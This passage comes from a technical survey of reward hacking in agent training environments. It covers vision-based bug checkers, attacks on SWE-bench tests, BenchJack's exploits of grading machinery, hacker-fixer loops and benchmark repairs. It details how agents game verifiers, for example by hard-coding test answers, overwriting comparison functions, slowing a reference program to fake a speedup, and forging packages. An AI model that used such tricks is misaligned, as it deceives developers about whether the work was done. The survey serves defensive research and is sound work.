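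A second review of the alarms helped less at Electronic Arts. Review by GPT-5 mini raised the share of correct alarms from 50% to 55%, while two other reviewers lowered it slightly. Showing the reviewer an old bug report with a similar description raised the share to 57%, but showing it a report with similar pictures instead lowered the share to 46%.

It would often be simpler to give the checker a description of what the designers intended. In the hockey method, testers can start with a list of scoring strategies they consider legitimate, and the agents then get no reward for those. Simulators of real robots should have fewer intended oddities than games, but they still have some. For example, the robot jumps back to its starting position when an episode ends, which looks like teleportation if the checker has no information about resets. PhysiXFails does not measure this kind of false alarm,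 because all its normal clips obey real-world physics.

### Faults that no camera shows

A video can only reveal faults that change the picture, and many of the faults in Section 1 do not. A contact penalty that is always 0 does not show on screen, and neither does a wrong signal at the end of an episode. The robot with more friction under one foot than the other appears to walk normally. A missing collision mesh is invisible until someone walks into the wall, so a checker that only has recordings can find it only if the player did so.

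The camera's position and frame rate also matter. Li and colleagues left out clips with low resolution or a blocked view, but the gripper often blocks the view of a camera on a robot's wrist. Zheng and colleagues sampled four frames per second. The can that PhysX threw out of its basket (Section 4) reached full speed in a single step of 0.004 seconds, and about 62 such steps fit between two of those frames. The video would show the can in the basket and then gone, which is enough to flag a problem but not to tell whether a physics fault or a clumsy movement by the robot caused it.

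Developers usually have access to a simulator's internal state, which they don't have for a video from the internet. They can record positions, contacts and rewards alongside the images and look up what happened between two frames. TITAN's kill-counter bug shows why these records are useful. A video of the fifth kill looks normal, and only a tester who knows that the task required six would notice the fault.

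## Searching software tasks for loopholes with attacking models

The kill counter in Section 5 marked a task as finished too early. Software tasks often have the same kind of fault because their reward comes from tests that check only part of what the task requires. To find such faults before training, researchers have a language model attack the tests by trying to earn the reward without completing the task.

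### How a coding task produces a reward

The best-known tasks come from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task starts from a real problem report, called an issue, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and submits a set of changes to the code, called a patch.

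The verifier then runs tests that fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, along with tests that already pass and should still pass, to check that the patch broke nothing else. The patch succeeds only if every test passes. The project developers' own change serves as the reference solution.

SWE-bench is a benchmark for evaluating agents, but training environments such as R2E-Gym have the same design and use the test result as the reward. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, the subset that most of the audits below examine.

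The agent never sees the tests, but this gives little protection in training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that an agent can learn from repeated rewards what a verifier wrongly accepts, without reading the verifier's code.

### Two opposite errors

A verifier can accept wrong work or reject correct work. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors in *Checking the Checkers* and found that test suites tend to accept wrong programs, while checkers that compare a final answer with a key tend to reject correct answers. For example, a checker that compares text may reject 0.5 if the key has 1/2. In one audit they cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers written in an equivalent form.

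In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how different verifier errors affect what a model learns. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimals, planting one error at a time in an otherwise correct verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models dropped the format and reached about the same accuracy somewhat later. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other learned to fool the program that identified the language.

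Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. One verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and mostly kept calculating properly. But once nearly every attempt earned the reward, it had little left to learn from, and Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model began writing programs it could not run and making up their output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier.

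The initial error rate poorly predicted the damage. A verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or too low did less harm than one that accepted errors in only one direction, even though the one-sided verifier initially accepted fewer wrong answers.

Rejecting correct work can do more harm than it did in these experiments, where the models could usually find some form of correct answer that the verifier accepted. If a verifier rejects every correct solution to a task, the agent learns nothing from that task. The GRPO formula in Section 2 suggests that rejecting only some correct solutions can be worse. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but only one passes, because the agent happened to guess the function name that the hidden tests expect. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so training reinforces the guess.

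### Attacking the tests and checking the attacks

Rajan measured how often the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accept incorrect patches. For each task, an attacking model received the issue, the tests that a fix has to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which it was not allowed to copy. The model proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue, and Rajan ran those it was confident about. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed, on 14 of the tasks.

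A patch that passes may be correct, so Rajan compared each one with the reference solution. Five were the same apart from trivial differences such as spacing. For the other 20, a second model wrote short programs that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran these on both the patch and the reference solution. Two patches matched the reference on every input, and 18 differed on at least one. One of the 18 changed its behaviour only when a test was calling it, and another returned the exact value that the test expected.

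On three of the 14 tasks, the attacker passed only with the true fix, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. The first version of the paper lacked this comparison and reported 28.6%.

A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found far more:

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the reference | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
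| Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

In the last setting, 28 of the 91 passing patches (31%) were the true fix, compared with 4% when the attacker had seen the fix it had to avoid. An attacker that doesn't know the fix can't deliberately avoid it, and many fixes are only a line or two long, so the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one. The model may also have memorized some fixes from its training data. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the reference solutions to particular SWE-bench tasks from memory.

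It is hard to say which of these rates matters most for training. The 57.8% is arguably too high, because an agent in training does not see the reference solution and a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. The last column uses a stricter count. But the attacker got only one try per task in each run, while an agent in training gets many, with a reward after each. More tries do lead to more hacked tasks. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 35 of the 49 tasks at least once across its three runs with the reference shown. The tasks also came from only two projects, an astronomy library and a web framework.

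Rajan also tried an easier check, whether published models pass the flagged tasks unusually often. Across 134 sets of results, the models' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked than on other tasks of the same difficulty, but most of this gap arose because the hacked tasks were easier to pass by any means. Even the uncorrected list of 14 tasks showed a gap of 14.1 points. A high pass rate therefore can't confirm that a task is hackable, and someone has to run the patches to find out.

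### What agents do with weak tests

A hackable task harms training only if the agent submits wrong patches that pass. Rajan therefore applied the same comparison to the patches from the 873 training rollouts described in Section 2. Of these patches, 530 behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input described in the issue.

A reviewing model judged 91 of the 169 to be harmless, for instance because they returned the same items in a different order, and 18 to be unclear. The remaining 60 are the 6.9% of wrong fixes reported in Section 2. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did, so the reference solution is also an imperfect standard for judging patches.

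A second model reviewed the cases without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 and called another 32 cases wrong, which puts the rate between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person checked the verdicts. Rajan found lower rates in two other public training sets, 5.4% in R2E-Gym's and at least 2.3% in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

Capable models seem to use far fewer loopholes than the tests allow. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, Rajan's attacker hacked 9 of 112 tasks (8%). Rajan also checked 1,344 passing patches from five of the top models on DeepSWE's public leaderboard and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. That count is a lower bound, and the models were being evaluated on the tasks, not trained on them.

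EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training models on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted loophole. An exploitable verifier and a secure one both score each attempt, and the difference between their scores measures how much the agent exploits the loopholes. Models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family learned to do this very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent exploits were honest attempts with bugs that the exploitable verifier missed.

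The result depended on the model, though. After fine-tuning on examples of some kinds of exploit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used other kinds in about 25% of cases without being asked to, while Qwen 3 32B did so in less than 5%. An audit with one attacker, or a training run with one model, may therefore be a poor guide to what another model will do.

### Attacking the grading machinery

Most of the exploits Rajan found used gaps in a particular task's tests. Other attacks target the system that runs the tests and records the score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to search a whole benchmark for such weaknesses.

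BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and where the grader handles anything the agent can influence. It then searches the code for eight classes of flaw, partly with fixed rules for detecting risky commands. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official grading program. The exploit may use only information and actions available to an ordinary agent. A high score on unsolved tasks confirms that the flaw is real.

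The last column of the table counts the benchmarks in which each class was a main cause of the successful attack. Some benchmarks had two main causes.

| Class of flaw | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code or data that the agent controls | 2 |
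| Prompt injection | The agent's text can manipulate a language model that grades it | 0 |
| Weak string matching | The right keywords are enough to pass | 1 |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The grader checks something easier than the task | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes results that the agent can alter | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it does not need | 0 |

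BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for one exploit to work on most of them. In SWE-bench Verified, the tests run in an environment that still contains files the agent created, and the grader accepts the results reported from there, so an agent can leave behind a file that changes those results.

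BenchJack's near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified is compatible with Rajan's much lower rates, because one flaw in the machinery that tasks share can make every task exploitable. Such a flaw is probably also more dangerous in training, since Section 2 suggested that an exploit takes over only if it is reusable, and this kind works on every task. Wang and colleagues also cite a model that did something similar unprompted, IQuest-Coder-V1, which got roughly a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying the fixes from the projects' commit history.

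Some newer benchmarks are harder to attack this way. When Rajan told an attacker to target the grading machinery of Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks, only one attack passed, by bypassing a check in a proof checker.

### Tests that reject correct work

An attacking model looks for wrong work that passes, so it will not find tests that reject correct work. Reviewers have to examine failed solutions to find those tests. OpenAI studied 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that wrong solutions pass, but OpenAI mainly reported that tests reject correct solutions.

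In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one set of tests loaded a function by a name that the issue never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue did not request. One such task came from a change that fixed three problems, but the task description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which its model often failed. Even if all the other tasks were sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

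GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, the software version that had introduced it. Training an agent on such a task would reward attempts that relied on memorized project history, as in the example of the guessed function name.

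OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each, labelling 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and labelled 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

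The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-based review found it in 4.1%. A missing test may be harder to notice than one that requires something odd, which is a good reason to attack the tests as well as read them. The benchmark's maintainers later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the new version and still found 23 hackable.

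Reviewing tasks by hand is slow. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a much cheaper method called BenchGuard, in which a language model reads a task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and environment settings together and looks for contradictions between them. An agent doesn't have to attempt the task, although its attempts can help. In one task, the instructions required a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the grader searched for their ordinary names.

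BenchGuard found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. Tu and colleagues also tested BenchGuard on 50 biology tasks in which experts had independently corrected 24 faults. Five models together found 20 of these for under $15 in total. The best single model found 13.

The models also found a reference solution that dropped two samples, a step the instructions didn't mention and the experts had missed. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know a solution well tend to overlook its unstated choices.

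The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, many of them duplicates or minor points. Checking the findings that matched none of the experts' corrections took less than an hour and turned up five additional likely inconsistencies. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related method to 168 benchmarks, using an auditing agent that can also run the code.

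### Testing a verifier with altered answers

Developers can test for both errors at once by giving a verifier altered copies of a correct answer. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of agent tasks on a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a list of correct actions. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a language model to judge free text.

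Froger and colleagues altered the correct actions in ways they knew would either preserve or spoil the result, then checked whether the verifier judged each version correctly. For example, a reworded email should still pass, while a reply to the wrong email should fail. These tests are quick to run, but they cover only mistakes the developers anticipated.

The researchers therefore also labelled 450 real agent runs by hand. The verifier agreed with 98% of the labels, and 99% of the runs it accepted were truly successful. When a language model judged whole runs by itself, only 53% of the runs it accepted were successful.

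An agent trained against the first version of this verifier still found an exploit. In search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user, it learned to fill the message with increasingly complex code. The message contained no useful answer, but it confused the judging model into accepting it. The researchers stopped this by adding a check of the message's style. (Section 8 covers exploits that appear only during training.)

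Testing graders on deliberately corrupted answers can also reveal faults that attacking models miss. Rajan corrupted the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks in known ways, such as by adding noise or removing values, and gave them to the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, although Rajan's attacking models had not hacked any of those five tasks. One of these graders checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it accepted tables whose other results were missing.

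### Rewarding agents for reporting flaws

The agent in training may find loopholes that no earlier attacker found, as the NetHack agent did in Section 2, so one proposal is to reward it for reporting them. After finishing a task, the agent would see its score. If it thought the score was too high, it could submit a report of the flaw instead of its work. A valid report would earn more than the exploit, and the developers would then fix the environment. A false report would earn a penalty. No experiment has tested this proposal yet.

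One objection is that the reward is a number used to update the model, and the model does not necessarily want it. Promising more reward for honesty would then work only if further training had taught the model to respond to such promises, and the same incentive problem would arise in that training.

This objection seems only partly right. Training can reinforce reports whether or not the model is pursuing the reward. Suppose the agent exploits a flaw in seven attempts, earning 1 point each time, and reports it in the eighth, earning 2. Under GRPO, the report gets an advantage of +2.65 and each exploit gets −0.38. The agent has to try reporting at least once for this to work, but a prompt could encourage that.

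Training the attacking model also creates a similar incentive problem, because something has to decide which of its reports are valid. If a language model decides, training will reward reports that fool it. People would be harder to fool, but they could not keep up with the thousands of attempts in a training run.

Some reports could be checked without relying on anyone's judgement. If an agent reports that it can read a file that should be off limits, an ordinary program can confirm this. For a more general exploit, the developers could give the agent's instructions to a weaker model and see whether that model's scores rise on other tasks. A report that the tests are too weak could include a supposedly wrong patch that passes them. The developers would have to compare the patch with the reference solution, as Rajan did, since it might be the true fix.

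If training punished the original exploit whenever the agent reported it, the agent might learn to exploit flaws without reporting them. The developers could instead reward only the report and exclude the rest of the rollout from training, but an agent that notices a flaw early would then have little reason to finish the task.

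## Repairing software tasks before training

Once an attack has shown that a task's tests accept wrong work, developers can discard the task or repair it. Repair usually means adding checks to the verifier. The new checks may miss other exploits, or they may reject correct solutions, which also harms training (Section 6). Good repair methods therefore include a repair gate, an automatic test that every proposed repair must pass before anyone uses it.

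### A hacker-fixer loop

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three leading models attack 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. The models hacked 323 of the tasks (16%) without access to the verifiers' code.

Tasks often needed more than one repair. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some attacks installed empty packages with the right names, some started a dummy process, and others replaced the program that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the expected answer. A check that blocks one of these tricks would still allow the other two.

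The researchers therefore repeat the attack after every repair. Three language models take the roles of hacker, fixer and solver:

1. The solver first tries the original task up to four times. If it never succeeds, the program leaves the task out.
2. The hacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task. It has three attempts and can see its earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop ends.
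3. The fixer studies the successful attack and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. If it decides that the hacker actually solved the task, it changes nothing.
4. The solver attempts the task honestly under the edited verifier. If it passes, the program keeps the edit. Otherwise the program discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.
5. The hacker attacks the new verifier, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds.

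The hacker can read the verifier's code, although an agent in training cannot. Reading the code helped on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors and the reward depends on how much faster a program runs than a reference program. One hacker saw from the code that it could slow down the reference program instead of speeding up its own. It found the reference program in memory and gave it useless extra work before each measurement, so the verifier reported a 93,862-fold speedup. A stronger model that could not read the verifier's code never found this trick in 49 attempts on the same task.

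Fixers working on different tasks also share their repairs, which saves work when the tasks use the same grading code. The final verifier for one KernelBench task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own fixer.

### When a repair blocks honest work

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash as hacker and fixer, then had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the repaired verifiers. All the KernelBench tasks they used share the same grading code, so they measured the results on one task, multiplying two matrices.

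| Verifier | Success of attacks based on published exploits | Success of attacks without hints | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| After the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After one more repair | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The loop's final verifier stopped every attack, but it also rejected every honest attempt. To save computation, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution in place of the solver. Most honest programs call a standard function that loads custom graphics code, and the task's instructions show how to use it. The reference solution never calls that function, so it still passed after the fixer blocked it.

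In round 11 a fixer happened to test the function, found the fault and corrected it. Two rounds later the faulty check was back because the fixer had copied it from the shared repairs again. After the loop ended, the researchers showed the fixer some honest solutions that had been rejected, and it removed the two checks responsible.

On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, a model acted as the solver. Attacks without hints succeeded 16.7% of the time, down from 39.2%, and attacks based on published exploits succeeded 39% of the time, down from 50%. The pass rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the agent had to debug a program for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The fixer added a check that compared the program's gradients with a reference, but the check also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different formula. One honest pass per round shows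 that at least one correct solution still works, but others may now be rejected.

A few tasks have no adequate repair. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but a verifier inside the same container cannot distinguish this from ordinary deletion.

### Protecting tasks against a stronger model

Developers often have to repair tasks before the model that will train on them exists. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested whether a weaker model's repairs can withstand a stronger attacker. (They count 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860 in the earlier audit, although they report the same number of successful attacks as Zhong and colleagues.)

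The method begins by isolating the verifier. The agent works in one sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. When it finishes, a program copies only the files that the task should produce into a fresh sandbox and runs the verifier there, so the agent cannot replace the system programs that the verifier uses. The program decides which files to copy by running the reference solution and recording what it changes. This initial list is deliberately broad, and the fixer can revise it later.

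The researchers then ran a hacker-fixer loop with GPT-5.6-Luna on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table shows how often attacks by the stronger Claude Opus 5 succeeded:

| Type of attack | Original tasks | Isolated verifier only | Isolated verifier and loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| With descriptions of published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| With access to the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

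Isolation alone and the loop alone are about equally effective against attacks without hints, which still succeeded 33.3% of the time with only the loop. Isolation matters far more against published exploits, which still succeeded 82.0% of the time with only the loop.

Repeating the attack also helped. Attacks without hints succeeded 18.3% of the time after two rounds and 13.1% after five, so the last ten rounds added little against this kind of attack. After a single repair based on up to 15 attacks, with the same checks for honest solutions, the success rate was 24.5%.

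A task from the astronomy library Astropy shows why. The fixer added its own tests, but the hacker replaced the function that compared the results with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the hacker overwrote that too, so the fixer built the comparison directly into the tests. The single repair had kept the original comparison function, and Opus 5 hacked that version in all three attempts when it could read the verifier, but it never hacked the loop's version.

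The remaining successes are concentrated in a few tasks. If every attack had a 12.1% chance of succeeding, at least one of three attempts would succeed on about 33 of the 102 tasks, but this happened on only 18. A developer with a stronger attacker could discard those 18 and keep the rest.

These repairs blocked little honest work. With Opus 5 as the solver, 93.1% of honest attempts passed before the repairs and 91.2% passed after. Each edit had to pass three gates. A model reviewed whether it changed what the task required, a program replayed known honest solutions, and a solver made a new attempt at the task. With none of these gates, attacks without hints succeeded less often, at 7.5%, but honest success fell to 71.2%, so comparing attack rates alone would have led to choosing the worse verifier.

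In one task, all 11 stored solutions passed when replayed after an edit, but a fresh attempt exposed a fault. The new solution needed a file that the edited list no longer included. The fixer put the file back and kept its other checks.

It is unclear which attack rate best predicts what would happen in training. The 12.1% rate may be the better predictor because the agent would not normally see the verifier. But the agent could learn from repeated rewards what the verifier accepts (Section 6), and attacks with access to the verifier's code still succeeded 63.1% of the time. On the other hand, the researchers told Opus 5 to cheat, and an agent in training is usually not told to do so. Zeng and colleagues leave testing the repaired tasks in training to future work.

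### Why repairs have to be run

A language model can also propose a repair and judge from the text alone whether it works. Rajan tested this on 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 8 of which were truly hackable. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests for them, and a judging model decided whether each test would block a particular exploit. Rajan then ran the tests to check whether each one passed on the reference solution and failed on the exploit, as a good test should.

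Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) failed. Some of the mistakes were basic. One test checked that a function decoded special characters in web pages, but the function is meant to encode them. If developers had added that test to a training task, it would have rejected the correct answer.

The judging model did not help much. Across four versions of the experiment, Rajan could check 61 of its judgments that a test blocked an exploit, and 30 were wrong. In 14 of these cases the test failed on the reference solution, and in the other 16 it passed on both the reference and the exploit. Discarding tests that failed on the reference removed only the first kind of error, and 16 of the remaining 42 judgments were still wrong. In the version that did not discard these tests, the judge rated 7 of the 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but only 1 was.

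The repair program had a bug. A later experiment had overwritten the program's file of exploits, so in the versions with the gate, the new tests targeted 20 exploits, 19 of which differed from the ones Rajan had confirmed. The program raised no error. This may partly explain why those versions repaired at most two tasks.

Rajan's later version requires every new test to pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong patch. Rajan applied it to the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, the coding agent from Section 2. By then, a search through more of the agent's rollouts had raised the number of confirmed wrong fixes from 60 to 324. The program found a test that met both conditions for 290 of them, but not for the other 34.

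This gate could still let through a test that is too strict. It checks each test against only one honest solution, as the KernelBench experiment did, so a test can meet both conditions and still reject a correct fix that differs from the reference. Using a few different honest solutions, as Zeng and colleagues do, would reduce this risk.

### Whether stronger tests train better agents

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on repaired coding tasks. They began with 21,099 tasks from three public collections and kept the 17,861 whose tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference solution. A model then wrote plausible but wrong patches and ran them against the tests. A wrong patch earned the full reward on 5,351 of these tasks, or about 30%.

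The researchers strengthened the tests for 4,909 of these tasks. The reference solution still had to pass, and every added check had to follow from the issue or from the software's established behaviour. They then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 4,889 of the tasks, one with the original tests and the other with the stronger ones.

After 200 training steps, the model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench Verified problems used for evaluation. The model trained with the original tests scored at most 55.5% in 350 steps. But the stronger tests made training progress look slower. By step 250, the model had solved 29.0% of its training tasks in all eight attempts, compared with 40.9% under the original tests.

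This seems to conflict with the MBPP experiment in Section 2, where weak tests had no detectable effect on ability. One possible reason is that these tasks involve changing large programs, not writing short exercises, and ignoring part of an issue may be a habit that carries over between tasks. The training program also stopped using a task once the model passed it in all eight attempts, so weak tests could remove tasks the model had not learned to solve. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since most of the paper's comparisons used only one run per setting.

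Some tasks had the opposite fault, with tests that required behaviour the issue never mentioned. For 1,233 tasks, the researchers kept the tests and rewrote the issue. This avoids weakening the tests, but the new text must not give away the solution.

### Repairing synthetic websites

A task can also be impossible because its environment is broken. This is common when language models generate whole websites for agents to practise on. An online shop may look convincing but have no working button for adding an item to the basket, so an agent that fails there learns nothing about shopping.

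In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 websites, including shops, banks and government services. Only 48.6% of the tasks on them could be completed. Their repair program represents each site as pages, links, database records and tasks. It uses predefined rules to find problems such as links to missing pages, and four instances of GPT-4 to look for faults that need more interpretation, such as a product that costs $49 on one page and $59 on another.

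The program repairs faults in order of dependence, so it restores a missing page before checking a task that needs it. After each repair, it rechecks only the affected parts of the site. It stops when no serious fault remains and it has found, for each task, a sequence of actions that completes it.

This raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%. That figure may be too favourable because the program uses a similar search to decide when to stop. People's success rate is more independent evidence, and it rose from 36.9% to 91.4%. Fixed rules alone raised the share of feasible tasks only slightly, to 53.2%, and people's success rate fell to 27.2%, so removing some faults does not necessarily make a site more usable.

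The researchers also trained small agents with PPO and tested them on new websites. With the full method, the agents succeeded in 58.7% of attempts. Removing the check that tasks could be completed lowered success to 38.5%, the largest drop from removing any one component. Removing only the more detailed rewards for partial progress lowered it to 42.6%, so much of the method's benefit also depends on reward design.

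### Repairs by people

People still make the final decisions when maintainers repair major benchmarks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe how they repaired the coding benchmark that OpenAI had found to be about 30% broken (Section 6). They repaired 391 of its 731 tasks and discarded 89.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty verifier or environment | 228 | 19 |
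| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Two audits by language models flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags, about two hours per task, and rejected every flag on 45 tasks. A final review changed another 340 tasks, often with only small corrections to the grading files.

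The engineers had a person do the solver's job. After one engineer had edited a task's instructions, a second, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new text. The maintainers used the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In one task, the program had to report the names of installed applications. The instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". One added phrase fixed the mismatch.

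The maintainers also moved grading to a clean container. Under the old system, a script could pass without changing the project's code by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". When they had no internet access, some agents forged software packages they could not download. These attempts passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed in the clean container.

The main gap was weak tests, which let wrong solutions pass. The engineers did not write new tests, so they discarded almost every task in which they noticed this fault, and the tasks in which they missed it stayed in the set. In one of the 23 tasks that Rajan later hacked (Section 6), the patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another patch was supposed to block unsafe command-line arguments but rejected only the two that the tests used. Dan and colleagues'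 audits were poorly suited to finding such cases. One compared the instructions, tests and reference solution without running anything, and the other investigated only failed attempts, so it could not find wrong solutions that passed. Rajan has since written a test for each of the 23 tasks that blocks the confirmed exploit.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents helped produce Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agents collected bug reports and records of past attempts, proposed repairs and ran the reference solutions. They could not change the benchmark themselves, and its maintainers approved each repair. The new version corrects 28 of the 89 tasks.

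The agents' flags were a useful starting point but were not reliable on their own. The agents flagged 71.4% of the tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, and 57.1% of the flagged tasks were repaired. Both figures are probably too high, because the maintainers partly used the agents' work to choose which tasks to repair.

Many of the old tests were too strict. On five tasks, the share of attempts that passed rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mainly because the verifier stopped rejecting correct solutions. Other tasks allowed too little memory or time, so the maintainers raised any tight limit to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier needed. The repairs changed individual agents' overall scores by up to 12 percentage points.

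These repairs also missed some weak tests. Rajan replayed 142 successful attempts from the public leaderboard of the previous version and found four wrong solutions on two tasks, neither of which version 2.1 fixed. In one task, the agent had to write a program that draws random numbers from a given distribution. The test used only the standard bell curve, so it accepted a program that gave wrong results for lopsided distributions.

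Some repaired tasks will probably break again. In 12 of the 28 faulty tasks, something outside the task, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since the task's release. The maintainers removed these dependencies or pinned their versions where they could. Buchanan and colleagues found that every fault of this kind also made the reference solution fail, so regularly rerunning the reference solutions would detect such faults without a language model.

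## Repairing tasks while training runs

All the repairs in Section 7 took place before training, so they could block only exploits that someone had already found. As an agent trains, it can find exploits that were beyond it at the start. For example, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, built 256 coding tasks with known loopholes and first tried to repair them before training, using exploits that the agent's starting version produced. This led to repairs on only nine tasks. In the last ten steps of training, 62% of the agent's rollouts were exploits.

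Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

### Predicting when hacking will start

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are exploits. They used GRPO to train language models on programming problems with one of two loopholes. Depending on the loophole, the model could replace the function that ran the tests or pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the problem statement.

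Some models that cheated more often at the start took much longer to reach onset than models that cheated less. The time to onset depended on the order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task and the learning rate, and it varied between runs with identical settings.

SimHack therefore simulates a very simplified version of the training run. For each task, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, an exploit or something else. It samples a batch of attempts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities, giving each attempt a weight similar to its GRPO advantage. An exploit on one task can make exploits on other tasks more likely. SimHack learns the size of all these effects from records of real runs.

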